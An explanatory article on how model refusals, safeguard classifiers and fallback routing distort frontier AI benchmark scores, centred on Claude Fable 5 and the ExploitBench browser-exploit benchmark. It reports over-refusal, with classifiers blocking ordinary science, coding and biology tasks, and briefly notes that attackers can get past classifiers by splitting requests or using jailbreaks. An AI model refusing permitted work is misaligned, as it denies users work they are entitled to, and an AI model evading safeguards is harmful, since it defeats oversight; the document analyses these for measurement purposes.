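# Frontier model benchmark tables and independent tests that count refusals

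## How a refusal enters a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. AI companies, or "labs", use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a lab releases a new model, it normally publishes a vendor table, a grid of benchmark scores for that model and, in most cases, its rivals. Independent testers then run the same or similar benchmarks on the version that customers can buy. In 2026 their scores have sometimes differed widely from the lab's.

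One reason is that models refuse. A refusal here means any task left unattempted because the model declines it or the provider blocks the request. Cybersecurity benchmarks are especially likely to trigger refusals because their tasks require a model to find software flaws or write code that exploits them, and a criminal would request the same things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of large AI developers, calls the field inherently dual-use because the ability to spot a weakness helps both attackers trying to get in and defenders trying to patch it. Some cybersecurity scores in vendor tables come from runs in which the lab had switched off its safeguards. An outside tester with an ordinary account cannot do that and has to decide how to record unanswered tasks.

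### From task to percentage

A score depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It uses the term "evaluation protocol" for all the procedures behind a result: which tasks to include, how to phrase them, how to query the model and how to mark its output.

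*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well nine models handle penetration testing, which means authorised attempts to break into a computer system to find its weak points. Its 346 tasks cover 12 vulnerable web systems. Five security experts built the systems and worked out the reference answers by hand.

The harness is the software that gives a model its prompt, tools, budget and number of attempts. When PentestEval tests exploit writing, the harness gives the model a description of one weakness, the target's address and the purpose of the attack. The model has to return a Python script or a command for a standard security tool. The harness matters more in other cyber tests, which let the model use hacking tools over many steps. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers equip and prompt their models differently for such tests, and that the results are hard to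 compare because there is no standard. Two scores for the same model can therefore differ even if it never refuses a task.

The effect of refusals on a score also depends on how many attempts the benchmark allows. PentestEval takes a single response to each prompt and repeats the whole test three times. Other benchmarks use the pass@k rule, which gives credit if any one of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that randomly declines a task half the time, and solves it whenever it tries, would average 50% over many attempts but have about a 97% chance of at least one success in five. If a filter blocks the request every time, both figures are zero.

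The last step is grading, which may be done by an ordinary program or a second language model with a marking scheme. For exploits, PentestEval checks whether the code runs without syntax errors and whether the attack has its intended effect. The nine models averaged 0.69 on syntax and 0.26 on effect. This kind of grader has no separate mark for refusals, so a refusal and a broken exploit both score zero unless somebody reads the transcripts.

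### Where the refusal comes from

Some refusals come from the model itself. Labs train models on examples of requests to turn down, then reinforce the behaviour with feedback from people or other AI systems. These refusals usually appear as ordinary text. The Frontier Model Forum describes safe-completion training, which teaches a model to answer the educational part of a dual-use question and leave out the operational steps. If a benchmark task asks for a working exploit, such an answer won't contain one, and evaluators have to judge whether to count it as a refusal or a failure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about subtle refusals of this kind. It advises evaluators to read transcripts and to supplement their reading with keyword searches and automated scanners. Humans should check a sample of the scanners' verdicts.

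A block can also come from a safeguard classifier, a separate system that screens requests or outputs and can stop them regardless of what the model would have done. The classifier may be another language model instructed to do the screening, a smaller model the lab trained for the job, or a lightweight probe that monitors the main model's internal activity as it generates text.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes what the customer's software receives when a classifier blocks a request. The reply has the same status code as a successful one, gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and can include a label naming the policy area, such as cyber or biology. If the block came before any output, the text field is empty. A harness that checks only for error codes will therefore treat the block as an answer and pass an empty string to the grader. *Handle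 streaming refusals* explains that in Anthropic's models from Claude 4 onwards, a classifier can also stop a reply partway through, and the company tells developers to discard the partial text. According to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both appear as "refusal". A tester who logs only that word, and not the label, cannot later determine which of the two happened.

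The customer may also get an answer from somewhere else. Fallback means sending a blocked request to another, usually weaker, model, which answers in place of the one requested. Anthropic offers this for several of its models, Claude Fable 5 among them. The programmer can name up to three substitutes or let the company pick one according to the policy area, and the reply states which model wrote it. A careful harness can keep count, but several details of the mechanism matter for scoring:

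- Only a classifier's block triggers the switch. If the model itself declines, no substitute steps in.
- If the substitute is overloaded, the refusal comes back after all. A score can depend on how busy the servers were that afternoon.
- After one switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute, for about an hour. Anthropic does this because it expects the requested model to meet the same block again.
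- If a classifier interrupts an answer that is streaming out piece by piece, the substitute carries on from the half-finished text. With streaming off, it starts afresh.

If one request is blocked near the start of a task with dozens of steps, a different model can end up doing most of the work. When streaming is on, the final answer may contain text from both models.

### The ceiling question and the customer's question

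A lab may test with its safeguards off for safety reasons rather than to flatter its model. The large developers have published frameworks that set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, for example, covers a model that can automate an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the lab needs to measure its capability ceiling, the most it can do without safeguards. Testing with safeguards on would make the reasoning circular: the model would score low because the safeguards work, and the lab would conclude from the low score that it needs no safeguards.

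Safeguards also fail. According to the Frontier Model Forum, refusal training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying ability intact. Further training can undo it, as can a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model past its own refusals. An attacker may get past a classifier by splitting one suspicious request into several innocent-looking ones. Anyone estimating the harm a model could do has to assume that some people will get past the safeguards, and wants to know what the model could then help them do.

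A company that wants a model to check its own servers has a different question: how much of this work will get done on our account? For that purpose the blocks are part of the product. A model that could have found the flaw but never looked for it leaves the customer with the flaw. What counts here is the score under production safeguards, meaning the refusal training, classifiers and monitoring that apply to ordinary customers. Their cost falls partly on people with nothing to hide, because a classifier cannot see who owns the server. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can set off its cyber category, an instance of over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request. (Some labs also run verified access programmes, which give vetted security users a model with fewer cyber restrictions, so the answer can depend on which customer is asking.)

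Both numbers are true, and a lab may well have both, since developers often test before they add any safety measures, again once the safeguards are in place, and again close to release. Readers need to know which one is reported. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice by the purpose of the test. It also describes a middle option, in which an evaluator looking for the upper bound rewords the prompts until the model refuses less, and records each change. The resulting score probably overstates what a customer with plainly worded requests would get, and it may still fall short of the upper bound.

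The same guidance advises outside evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap, mainly to catch a faulty or degraded copy of the model. This is sensible, but refusals can cause an equally large gap even when the copy works properly.

### Three scores from one run

After refusals are logged, someone has to decide how to count them, and there is no settled convention. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

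Suppose a benchmark has N tasks. The named model refuses R of them and solves S of the others. Its fallback then solves F of the R refused tasks. Three scores follow:

- Strict score = S / N. Refusals and fallback answers count as failures.
- Blended score = (S + F) / N. A solution counts whether the named model or its fallback produced it.
- Answered-only score = S / (N − R). Refused tasks drop out of the calculation.

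Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 49 of the other 70, and a fallback solves 12 of the 30 it refused. A rival model refuses none of the tasks and solves 60.

| Rule | Model that refuses 30 | Rival that refuses none | Refused tasks credited as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 49% | 60% | 0 of 30 |
| Blended | 61% | 60% | 12 of 30 |
| Answered-only | 70% | 60% | 21 of 30, in effect |
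| Upper limit | 79% | 60% | 30 of 30 |

Although neither model changes between rows, the rival wins comfortably under the strict rule, loses by one point under the blended rule and loses by ten under the answered-only rule.

The last column shows how many of the 30 refused tasks each rule counts as solved when a reader takes its score as an estimate of ability. The strict rule counts none, and the blended rule uses the fallback's result. The answered-only rule assumes that the model would have solved refused tasks at the same 70% rate as the rest, which makes 21. The run establishes only that the model would have scored between S / N and (S + R) / N, here 49% to 79%, if it had attempted every task. It would have needed to solve 11 of the 30 to match the rival, and a reader cannot tell from the log whether it would have done so.

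That range is as wide as the refusal rate, 30 points here, and is separate from statistical error. With 100 tasks, chance alone puts a margin of roughly ten points either way on a score near 50%. Adding tasks would shrink that margin but not the 30-point range, which would be the same on a benchmark of 10,000 tasks with 3,000 refusals.

Two of the rules, however, require no guesswork when used to describe a service. The strict score is the share of a customer's tasks that the requested model solves. The blended score is the share that either the requested model or its substitute solves for a customer with fallback, so it can change when the provider changes the substitute, even if the requested model stays the same.

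### Refused tasks are not a random sample

The answered-only score is unfair, even though it covers only the tasks a model tried, because refusals don't fall at random across the benchmark. Classifiers and refusal training select requests by their content. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that Claude Fable 5 fell back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in the firm's general index, mostly on science questions. In PentestEval, all the refusals were in the two stages that produce attack code, with none in the stages where a model gathers weaknesses, filters them or decides which to try next.

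If the refused tasks are also the hard ones, the answered-only score is too high. If the model in the example could have solved only 9 of its 30 refused tasks, its full score would be 58%, behind the rival, even though its answered-only score of 70% is ten points ahead. The answered-only score can also be too low. If the model could have solved 27 of the 30, its full score would be 76%. In cybersecurity, a score that is too high seems more likely, because safeguards target requests for working attacks, which tend to be difficult. This is a presumption, though, and may not hold for a particular benchmark.

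The two scores are also not directly comparable, because the refusing model's 70% covers only the 70 tasks it answered, while the rival's 60% covers all 100. A fairer comparison would use the rival's results on the same 70 tasks, of which the refusing model solved 49. Given its total of 60, the rival could have solved anywhere from 30 to 60 of them, or 43% to 86%. If it solved 50 of the 70 and 10 of the other 30, it beats the refusing model on the tasks both answered, by 71% to 70%.

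Answered-only scoring also rewards a model for refusing hard tasks. A model that attempted only the ten easiest tasks and solved them all would score 100%. The answered-only score means little without the refusal rate. Given both, a reader can calculate the strict score by multiplying the answered-only score by the share of tasks attempted. For example, a model that attempts 70% of tasks and solves 70% of those has a strict score of 49%.

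### Running the refused tasks again

Yang and colleagues followed a fourth practice. When a model clearly made no attempt at a task, either declining outright or returning only general safety advice, they ran the same prompt again and left the refused run out of the capability scoring. They treated dropped network connections in much the same way. This is reasonable for measuring the most a model can do, because a refused run gives no information about whether the model could have written the exploit. It is less suitable for estimating what customers will get, unless they also retry after every refusal.

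Repeating the refused runs instead of counting them as failures hardly affected the average score in this benchmark. Of 648 initial runs in the exploit-writing and exploit-revising stages, 6 (0.93%) ended in refusal, with 4 of 324 in the writing stage and 2 of 324 in the revising stage. Even if all four repeated exploit-writing runs had succeeded, counting the refusals as failures would have lowered the average success rate by only about one percentage point. Because there were so few refusals, the researchers could also infer that the benchmark's low scores came from failed attempts and not from blocked requests. The effect might have been larger for Claude 3.7, which accounted for three of the four exploit-writing refusals. If the runs were split evenly among the nine models, it refused 3 of its 36 runs at this stage, where its success rate was only 0.11.

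Rerunning refused prompts works when the second try gets an answer. PentestEval tested older models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, which rarely refused, so there was little to rerun. A classifier that blocks a prompt because of its content is likely to block the identical prompt again. Anthropic's practice of sending later requests straight to the substitute rests on this assumption. A tester who met 30 such blocks in 100 tasks could rerun them all and still have most of the 30 to account for.

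## Claude Fable 5: one model, several scores

Testers encountered many blocks of this kind when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic released a second model, Claude Mythos 5, the same day. According to its *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the release, the two models have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. Anthropic put Fable on general sale and released Mythos to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software.

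The difference between Mythos and Fable is a set of safeguard classifiers. Fable's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities. Another classifier covers building frontier language models. On the same test under the same conditions, the safeguards should therefore account for most of any gap between the two models' scores.

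In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had made the classifiers stricter than it would like to release the model sooner. It hardly tried to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones in biology and chemistry, so most requests in those fields go to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. Even an exam question about an ordinary chemical reaction can be sent to Opus 4.8.

In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 then answers automatically and the user sees a notice. Through the API, which developers and most testers use, the user gets a refusal and no answer unless the developer has turned on fallback. Two testers could therefore send Fable the same question, and one would get a good answer from Opus while the other gets only a refusal.

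For the first few days, one safeguard gave testers no sign that it had been triggered. When a request concerned developing frontier language models, Anthropic's system altered Fable's capabilities as it ran instead of blocking the request. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* calls this invisible throttling. Anthropic soon replaced it with a visible fallback, which its revised system card of 11 June describes. The safeguard covered a narrow range of topics, such as training pipelines and chip design, so few benchmarks probably triggered it. A tester who did trigger it would have recorded a poor answer from Fable rather than a refusal.

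### Anthropic's own table

The main results table in the system card has 26 rows. Fifteen give a score for Mythos only, seven for Fable only, and four for both. Fable's scores reflect its production safeguards and include any answers from Opus 4.8, so they are blended scores.

The classifiers made almost no difference in three of the four shared rows. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Mythos scored 95.5% and Fable 95%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, they scored 80.3% and 80%. Both scored 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer.

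The fourth is Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model works on coding tasks through a text command line. Mythos scored 88% and Fable 84.3%. Anthropic ran 445 trials, five for each of 89 tasks. In about 93 of Fable's trials (20.9%), a classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the work. Fable finished the other 79.1% alone, so its strict score cannot be higher than that. If Opus solved every trial it took over, Fable's strict score would be 63.4%. Opus scored 82.7% on the whole test by itself, and if it solved the same share of the trials it took over, Fable's strict score would be about 67%.

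In the table, Fable's 84.3% puts it just above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Opus 4.8 at 82.7%. Under strict scoring it falls below both, regardless of the results in the trials that were handed to another model.

A buyer can learn less from the table about the subjects where the classifiers are most active. It gives scores for Mythos but not Fable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, and BioMysteryBench, a biology test. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, but gives no score for Fable. The card therefore shows both models mostly on tests where they score alike.

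That may not be deliberate. Outside organisations ran the tests behind at least four of the seven Fable-only rows, and Anthropic discloses some of the omissions. It gives no separate Fable score for ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block such tasks. It also states that Fable did worse on LAB-Bench FigQA, a test of reading figures in biology papers, because a classifier flagged the images.

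The model names in the table do not always show whether the classifiers were on. Anthropic gives Mythos 79% on OfficeQA, a test built on old US Treasury documents, and notes that this run used the production set-up "including safeguards classifiers". The classifiers probably blocked little, because the documents are about government debt.

Anthropic gives two accurate accounts of Fable's cybersecurity performance, one with fallback to Opus 4.8 and one without. The system card's summary puts Fable's performance close to that of Opus 4.8, since Opus takes over when the cyber classifiers trigger. A defender who buys Fable with fallback therefore gets roughly Opus 4.8's performance. The launch announcement has a chart of cyber tests that Anthropic ran with fallback off, in which Fable made no progress. This chart shows how well the classifiers stop an attacker who doesn't try to evade them.

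### The blended 64.9

Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis access to Fable before its release, and Artificial Analysis tested it with fallback on. Fable scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined ten benchmarks at the time. That was the highest score so far, about five points above GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was second, and The Decoder put Fable's gain over it at 5.7%, which works out to 3.5 points.

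Part of the 64.9 comes from Opus, which answered in about 8% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis did not publish a strict version of the index, but we can estimate a strict score for one component, Humanity's Last Exam. Fable scored 53% on it with fallback on 9% of questions, so its strict score must lie between 44% and 53%. Opus 4.8 alone scored about 46%, a little more than seven points lower. If Opus solved the blocked questions at that rate, it contributed about four points, and Fable's strict score would be about 49%, still higher than Opus's.

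Fable would have lost its lead there only if Opus had solved more than three-quarters of the blocked questions, far above its usual rate. Terminal-Bench is different because the classifiers were triggered more than twice as often and the leading models scored within two points of one another. Whether fallback changes a ranking depends on how often it happens, how many of the blocked questions the substitute solves, and how close the rival models' scores are.

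### How an average can hide a 38-point fall

Vals AI, another independent testing firm, got so many refusals through the API that it also ran Fable with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives an overall score of 75.15% on the Vals Index, which was first place at the time. The firm also published a second, strict set of scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports both sets but gives the blended index score as 75.14%.

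The table below shows how strict scoring changed those results. It also includes Fable 5.1, the successor that Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, with figures from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1's fallback models were Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5.

| Benchmark | Model | Blended | Strict | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, June | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 |
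| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 |
| Vals Index, September | Fable 5.1 | 67.87% | 66.85% | 1.02 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 5.99 |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.21 |

Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, but its overall index score changed by only about a fifth of a point.

Such a fall barely changes an average if the benchmark has little weight. Strict scoring can lower a benchmark's score but never raise it, so a rise elsewhere cannot have offset the fall in GPQA. If GPQA made up 1% of the Vals Index, its fall would have taken 0.38 points off the total. The whole index fell by 0.22, so GPQA's weight must be below 0.6%, and most likely it is not part of the index. The index's stability is good news for customers whose work resembles its tasks, but it is irrelevant to anyone who wants to ask about chemistry.

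The effect would be larger, but still muted, in an index that includes GPQA. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index a week after Fable's launch, it gave GPQA a weight of 6%. At that weight, a fall of 37.62 points on GPQA would lower the overall score by 2.3 points. Fable then led Opus 4.8 by four points, so it would lose more than half of that lead, and a reader could not tell from the total which subject was responsible.

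The two GPQA scores also give a range for how often the classifiers blocked Fable. Opus must have solved the 37.62% of questions that make up the difference, so Fable refused at least that many. Fable solved 55.56% itself, so it refused at most 44.44%. The classifiers therefore sent about 38% to 44% of the questions to Opus, in a test that Anthropic would presumably regard as harmless.

The switch reduced accuracy very little on those questions. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) gives Opus 92.42% on GPQA Diamond on its own, less than a point below the blended score and well within the margin of error. Anthropic's 94.1% for Mythos is also close. Fable's strict score is low because the switch kept it from answering those questions, and nothing here suggests that it is bad at science.

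Which score applies depends largely on how a customer uses the model. Customers who use Anthropic's apps or have turned on fallback can expect about 93%, the blended score. A developer who calls the API with its default settings can expect the strict score of 56%, with most of the remaining questions coming back empty. The strict score is also the right one for deciding whether to pay for Fable specifically. Fable costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word). That is twice the price of Opus 4.8, which answers graduate science questions about as well when asked directly.

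Fallback made up for much less of the loss on SRE Bench, a set of 262 tasks on which Vals tested Fable 5.1. A substitute took part in 195 of the tasks, or 74%. The percentages work out to 60 tasks solved by the combined system, 28 of them by Fable without help. That leaves 32 successes among the 195 tasks with a substitute, or about 16%.

Fable worked on 67 tasks without a substitute and solved 28, so its answered-only score is 42%, four times its strict score. The 42% overstates its ability if the classifiers blocked the harder tasks. The substitutes' low success rate is consistent with that, but Opus may simply be weaker at this work. On Terminal-Bench, substitutes took part in only 23 of 267 attempts, and 16 of those succeeded.

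### When the model changes in the middle of a task

GPQA questions are short, and either Fable or Opus answers each one. Agents' Last Exam sets long professional tasks that take a model many steps and end in a result the testers can check. The testers ran Fable in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which switches to Opus automatically. Claude's Benchmark Problems explains that the tool recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

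Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. The classifiers flagged science work as cybersecurity or biology, and Opus took over partway through. The testers then compared Fable with other models both on the tasks it had done alone and on the full set.

| Tasks | Fable 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Those Fable handled alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| All tasks, with fallback | 22.0% | 24.0% |

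GPT-5.5 leads Fable by one point in the first row and by two in the second. The first row is a better measure of ability because it compares the two models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% in that comparison, so Fable did much better than the model that replaces it and about as well as GPT-5.5.

The refused tasks seem to have been about as hard as the others, at least for GPT-5.5, whose score only rose from 23.8% to 24.0% when they were added. This is evidence against the presumption that safeguards tend to block the harder tasks, but one benchmark can't overturn it. These were also science tasks that the classifiers had flagged too broadly, so there is less reason to expect the blocked ones to be harder.

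The figures for Fable are slightly inconsistent, however. The pass rate on the tasks that Opus took over was 17.6%. If those tasks were 35% of the total, the overall score should be about 21.0%, but the published score is 22.0%, which would require a share of about 15%. Perhaps the 35% includes refusals that did not lead to a switch, or comes from a different set of runs, but the article does not explain the difference. The testers did not report the strict score, which would be about 15% if Opus took over 35% of the tasks and 19% if it took over 15%, well behind GPT-5.5 in both cases.

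The 17.6% reflects both models' work, since Fable had started those tasks. It is slightly higher than Opus's score on the untouched tasks, which Opus ran from start to finish. Fable's early steps may have helped, or the tasks may have suited Opus better. These results should be kept separate from those of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a later edition with 122 public tasks, where the leading models pass more than 40%.

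### ARC Prize's missing score

ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, produced no verified score for Fable at launch because of Anthropic's data retention policy, not because of refusals. Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers on Fable and Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse, and customers cannot opt out. ARC Prize's verified tests use a private set of problems, and running them would have put the whole set on Anthropic's servers for that period.

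Anthropic has promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee views it and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. ARC Prize chose not to rely on that promise. A private test is valuable because no developer has seen the questions, and an organisation that compares many developers has good reason to apply the same rule to each. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could run the test without handing over the problems.

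Other testers held back some of their private prompts for the same reason. A blank in a table is therefore not evidence of a poor result or of a classifier blocking the test. The missing scores do bias the public record a little, because the available scores come disproportionately from benchmarks whose owners were willing to share the questions.

### The same name in later months

Fable's scores also changed after launch. Anthropic suspended access to both models within about a week, then restored it. Mercor, which builds tests of professional work, compares the June and restored versions in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. It attributes the main difference to a new cybersecurity classifier that flags more harmless coding requests and sends them to Opus 4.8.

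On APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, the returning Fable scored 54.8%, roughly ten points lower than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from the half of the test in which the model has to find faults using the records a running system produces. Its score there fell 19 points, from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score on the integration half fell two points, from 61.33% to 59.33%. The overall score again understates the drop for customers who mainly want help with debugging.

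Mercor doesn't report how many prompts were blocked, so the link to the classifier is an inference, though a good one. Diagnosing a fault in a live system resembles looking for a weakness in it, and on APEX-Agents, a test of office work where few requests look like hacking, the score barely moved, from 43.6% to 43.3%. But a change elsewhere in the model or the service could still be the cause. Either way, the "Claude Fable 5" in a table from June is a different product from the one in a table from after its return.

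Changes to the benchmarks cause further confusion. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 64.9 on 9 June and 60 on 16 June. The fall came with version 4.1 of the index, which replaced three component tests with harder editions, removed another and changed the weights. By September the firm listed Fable at 62 and Fable 5.1 at 66 in the same comparison (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Comparing the 66 with the original 64.9 would suggest a gain of about one point, but the gain on a common scale was four.

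The error would be worse with Vals. Its index had Fable 5 at 75.15% in June and Fable 5.1 at 67.87% in September, which looks like a decline of seven points. But by October, Vals's page for Fable 5 showed 66.54%, so the index had changed as well as the model. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same edition of the index and use the same rule for refusals.

### Sessions, tasks and tokens

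A buyer who wants to know how often fallback happens will find several rates, which range from 2% to 74%.

| Source | Model | Fallback rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | Under 5% | Customer sessions |
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5 | About 8% | Tasks in the Intelligence Index |
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5 | 2% | GDPval-AA tasks |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 20.9% | Terminal-Bench trials |
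| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5.1 | About 4% | Output tokens in the Intelligence Index |
| Vals AI | Fable 5.1 | 74.4% | SRE Bench tasks |

The first two figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure comes from real use, where most people are presumably writing code or documents, while the Intelligence Index contains many science questions. *Claude Fable 5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of only 2% on GDPval-AA, which sets realistic office tasks. A biologist could be blocked in nearly every session while the average for all customers stayed below 5%.

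The units differ too. A session can contain many requests, and it counts if even one of them falls back. If every session has 20 requests and 5% of sessions contain exactly one fallback, then fallback affects 5% of sessions but only 0.25% of requests. On a benchmark of single questions, each task is one request.

Measuring the fallback rate in tokens instead of tasks can change which model has the higher rate, because longer answers count for more. Take a benchmark of 1.09 million tokens, with 90 short questions that need 1,000 tokens each and 10 long tasks that need 100,000 each. If a substitute answers eight of the short questions for one model, that model's fallback rate is 8% of tasks and 0.7% of tokens. If a substitute takes over one long task halfway through for another model, the rate is 1% of tasks and 4.6% of tokens.

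The drop from 8% for Fable 5 to 4% for Fable 5.1 does not show that Anthropic halved the number of blocks, because the index also changed between the two tables, giving more weight to long tasks. The number may have fallen, but these two figures cannot establish that.

To work out limits for the strict score, as with Humanity's Last Exam above, a reader needs the per-task rate for that particular benchmark. The overall 8% can't be used to correct the 64.9, because the index weights whole benchmarks, not individual tasks. The token rate doesn't help either, since 4% of tokens could have come from a handful of tasks or from hundreds.

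Even refusal rates in the same unit can differ because the model was run in different harnesses. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks and recorded 10,552 attempts. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable refused 16.8% of the time in the Claude Code harness and 49.3% in the Pi harness. Pi produced more refusals on every benchmark LatchBio tested. Opus 5 had shown the reverse pattern on everything except the biosecurity tests, so a tester cannot correct for the harness with a fixed adjustment.

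LatchBio also found that most refusals in the biosecurity tests came almost immediately, which suggests that a classifier had blocked the prompt itself. In the other tests, most came after Fable had started its analysis. Before these later blocks, Fable had produced a median of about 1,900 tokens and run a median of four commands. In 40% of these attempts, it had opened a file in a format common in single-cell biology. In those cases, the data in the file rather than the question may have set off the classifier.

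LatchBio was reluctant to quantify Fable 5.1's improvement over Opus 5 because so many results were missing. On one of its benchmarks, TxBench-PP, Fable had answered 7 of 100 tasks. The company instead described individual tasks where Fable reasoned better. In one, Fable found that a tool's default setting would let in the wrong genetic variants. LatchBio also advised users to turn on a fallback model so that they wouldn't lose completed work if Fable was blocked late in a task.

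## ExploitBench: public and restricted models on the same browser flaws

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so safeguards explain most of the difference between their scores. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a comparison from the month before their release, is harder to interpret. It tested nine models on the same 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use, took full control of V8 through 18 of the flaws. The other eight models, all open to the public, did not take full control through any of them in the same test.

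That gap may reflect ability, refusals or both.

### Sixteen flags in five tiers

V8's developers have already patched all 41 flaws. For each one, a model gets the vulnerable version of V8 with its source code, a short description of the flaw, and the patch, which shows where the flaw was. It does not get a proof of concept. An attacker is in much the same position when a patch has been released but some users haven't installed it.

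Many earlier benchmarks gave a model full marks for crashing a program. Lee and Brumley argue that this hides whether the model could also take the program over, so they split the work into 16 flags in five tiers.

| Tier | What the model has to show | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input runs the faulty code | 2 |
| 4 | Its input triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 |
| 3 | It has limited control over memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 |
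| 2 | It can read, write or locate memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | It controls what the program does next, or runs code of its own choice | 2 |

ExploitBench leaves on V8's standard defences, including the sandbox, which confines the damage from a flaw to one region of memory. Even reaching tier 1 does not give control over the whole computer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an account of the benchmark by Anthropic staff, compares tier 1 to taking over one browser tab.

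An ordinary program grades the attempts, with no language model as judge. To check whether a model has triggered the flaw, the program runs the model's file on the faulty and repaired versions of V8 and compares the results. For the top three tiers, it sets challenges with random values that an exploit can meet only if it has the control being tested. The exploit must pass three rounds, each with fresh values, so an answer copied from an earlier round or a published write-up fails. An exploit that works two times out of three also gets no credit, which makes the scores slightly conservative.

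### 300 turns, three runs, three arms

A run lasts at most 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool call. Lee and Brumley rejected a spending limit because it would penalise expensive models, and a time limit because it would penalise models on slow servers. However, a turn limit does not equalise computing effort. The average run cost about $204 for Mythos Preview, by the researchers' estimate, and $51 for GPT-5.5.

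Each model gets three runs at each flaw, and the headline figures include anything it achieved in at least one run. Like other pass@k scoring, this works for measuring the most a model can do, but it hides occasional refusals.

The benchmark has three arms, which differ in how much help the harness gives:

- In the plain arm, every model gets the same prompt and the same six tools, with no further help. Lee and Brumley treat this as the main result.
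- In the coached arm, the harness also sends automatic reminders. It tells a model to submit its work after 50 turns without doing so, to wrap up when three-quarters of the turns are gone, and to carry on if it stops early.
- In the third arm, the vendor's own command-line tool replaces the common harness. Only GPT-5.5 ran in this arm, using OpenAI's Codex.

The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage in the plain arm.

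| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside it | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
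| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Codex, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw, at about a fifth of the cost per run. It had already earned every other flag on that flaw in the plain arm, so Codex added only the last step. Coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22. Gemini's count fell from 16 to 8 with coaching, as API failures that cut runs short roughly tripled.

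Lee and Brumley expected public models to catch up, and OpenAI has since reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra.

### Who had access to what

According to the paper, the researchers reached Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement and the other eight models through their providers' general APIs. Lee and Brumley explain on the benchmark's website that they had enrolled in OpenAI's and Anthropic's verified access programmes so that refusals would not interfere with the results. They warn that anyone using a normal account should expect some models to refuse.

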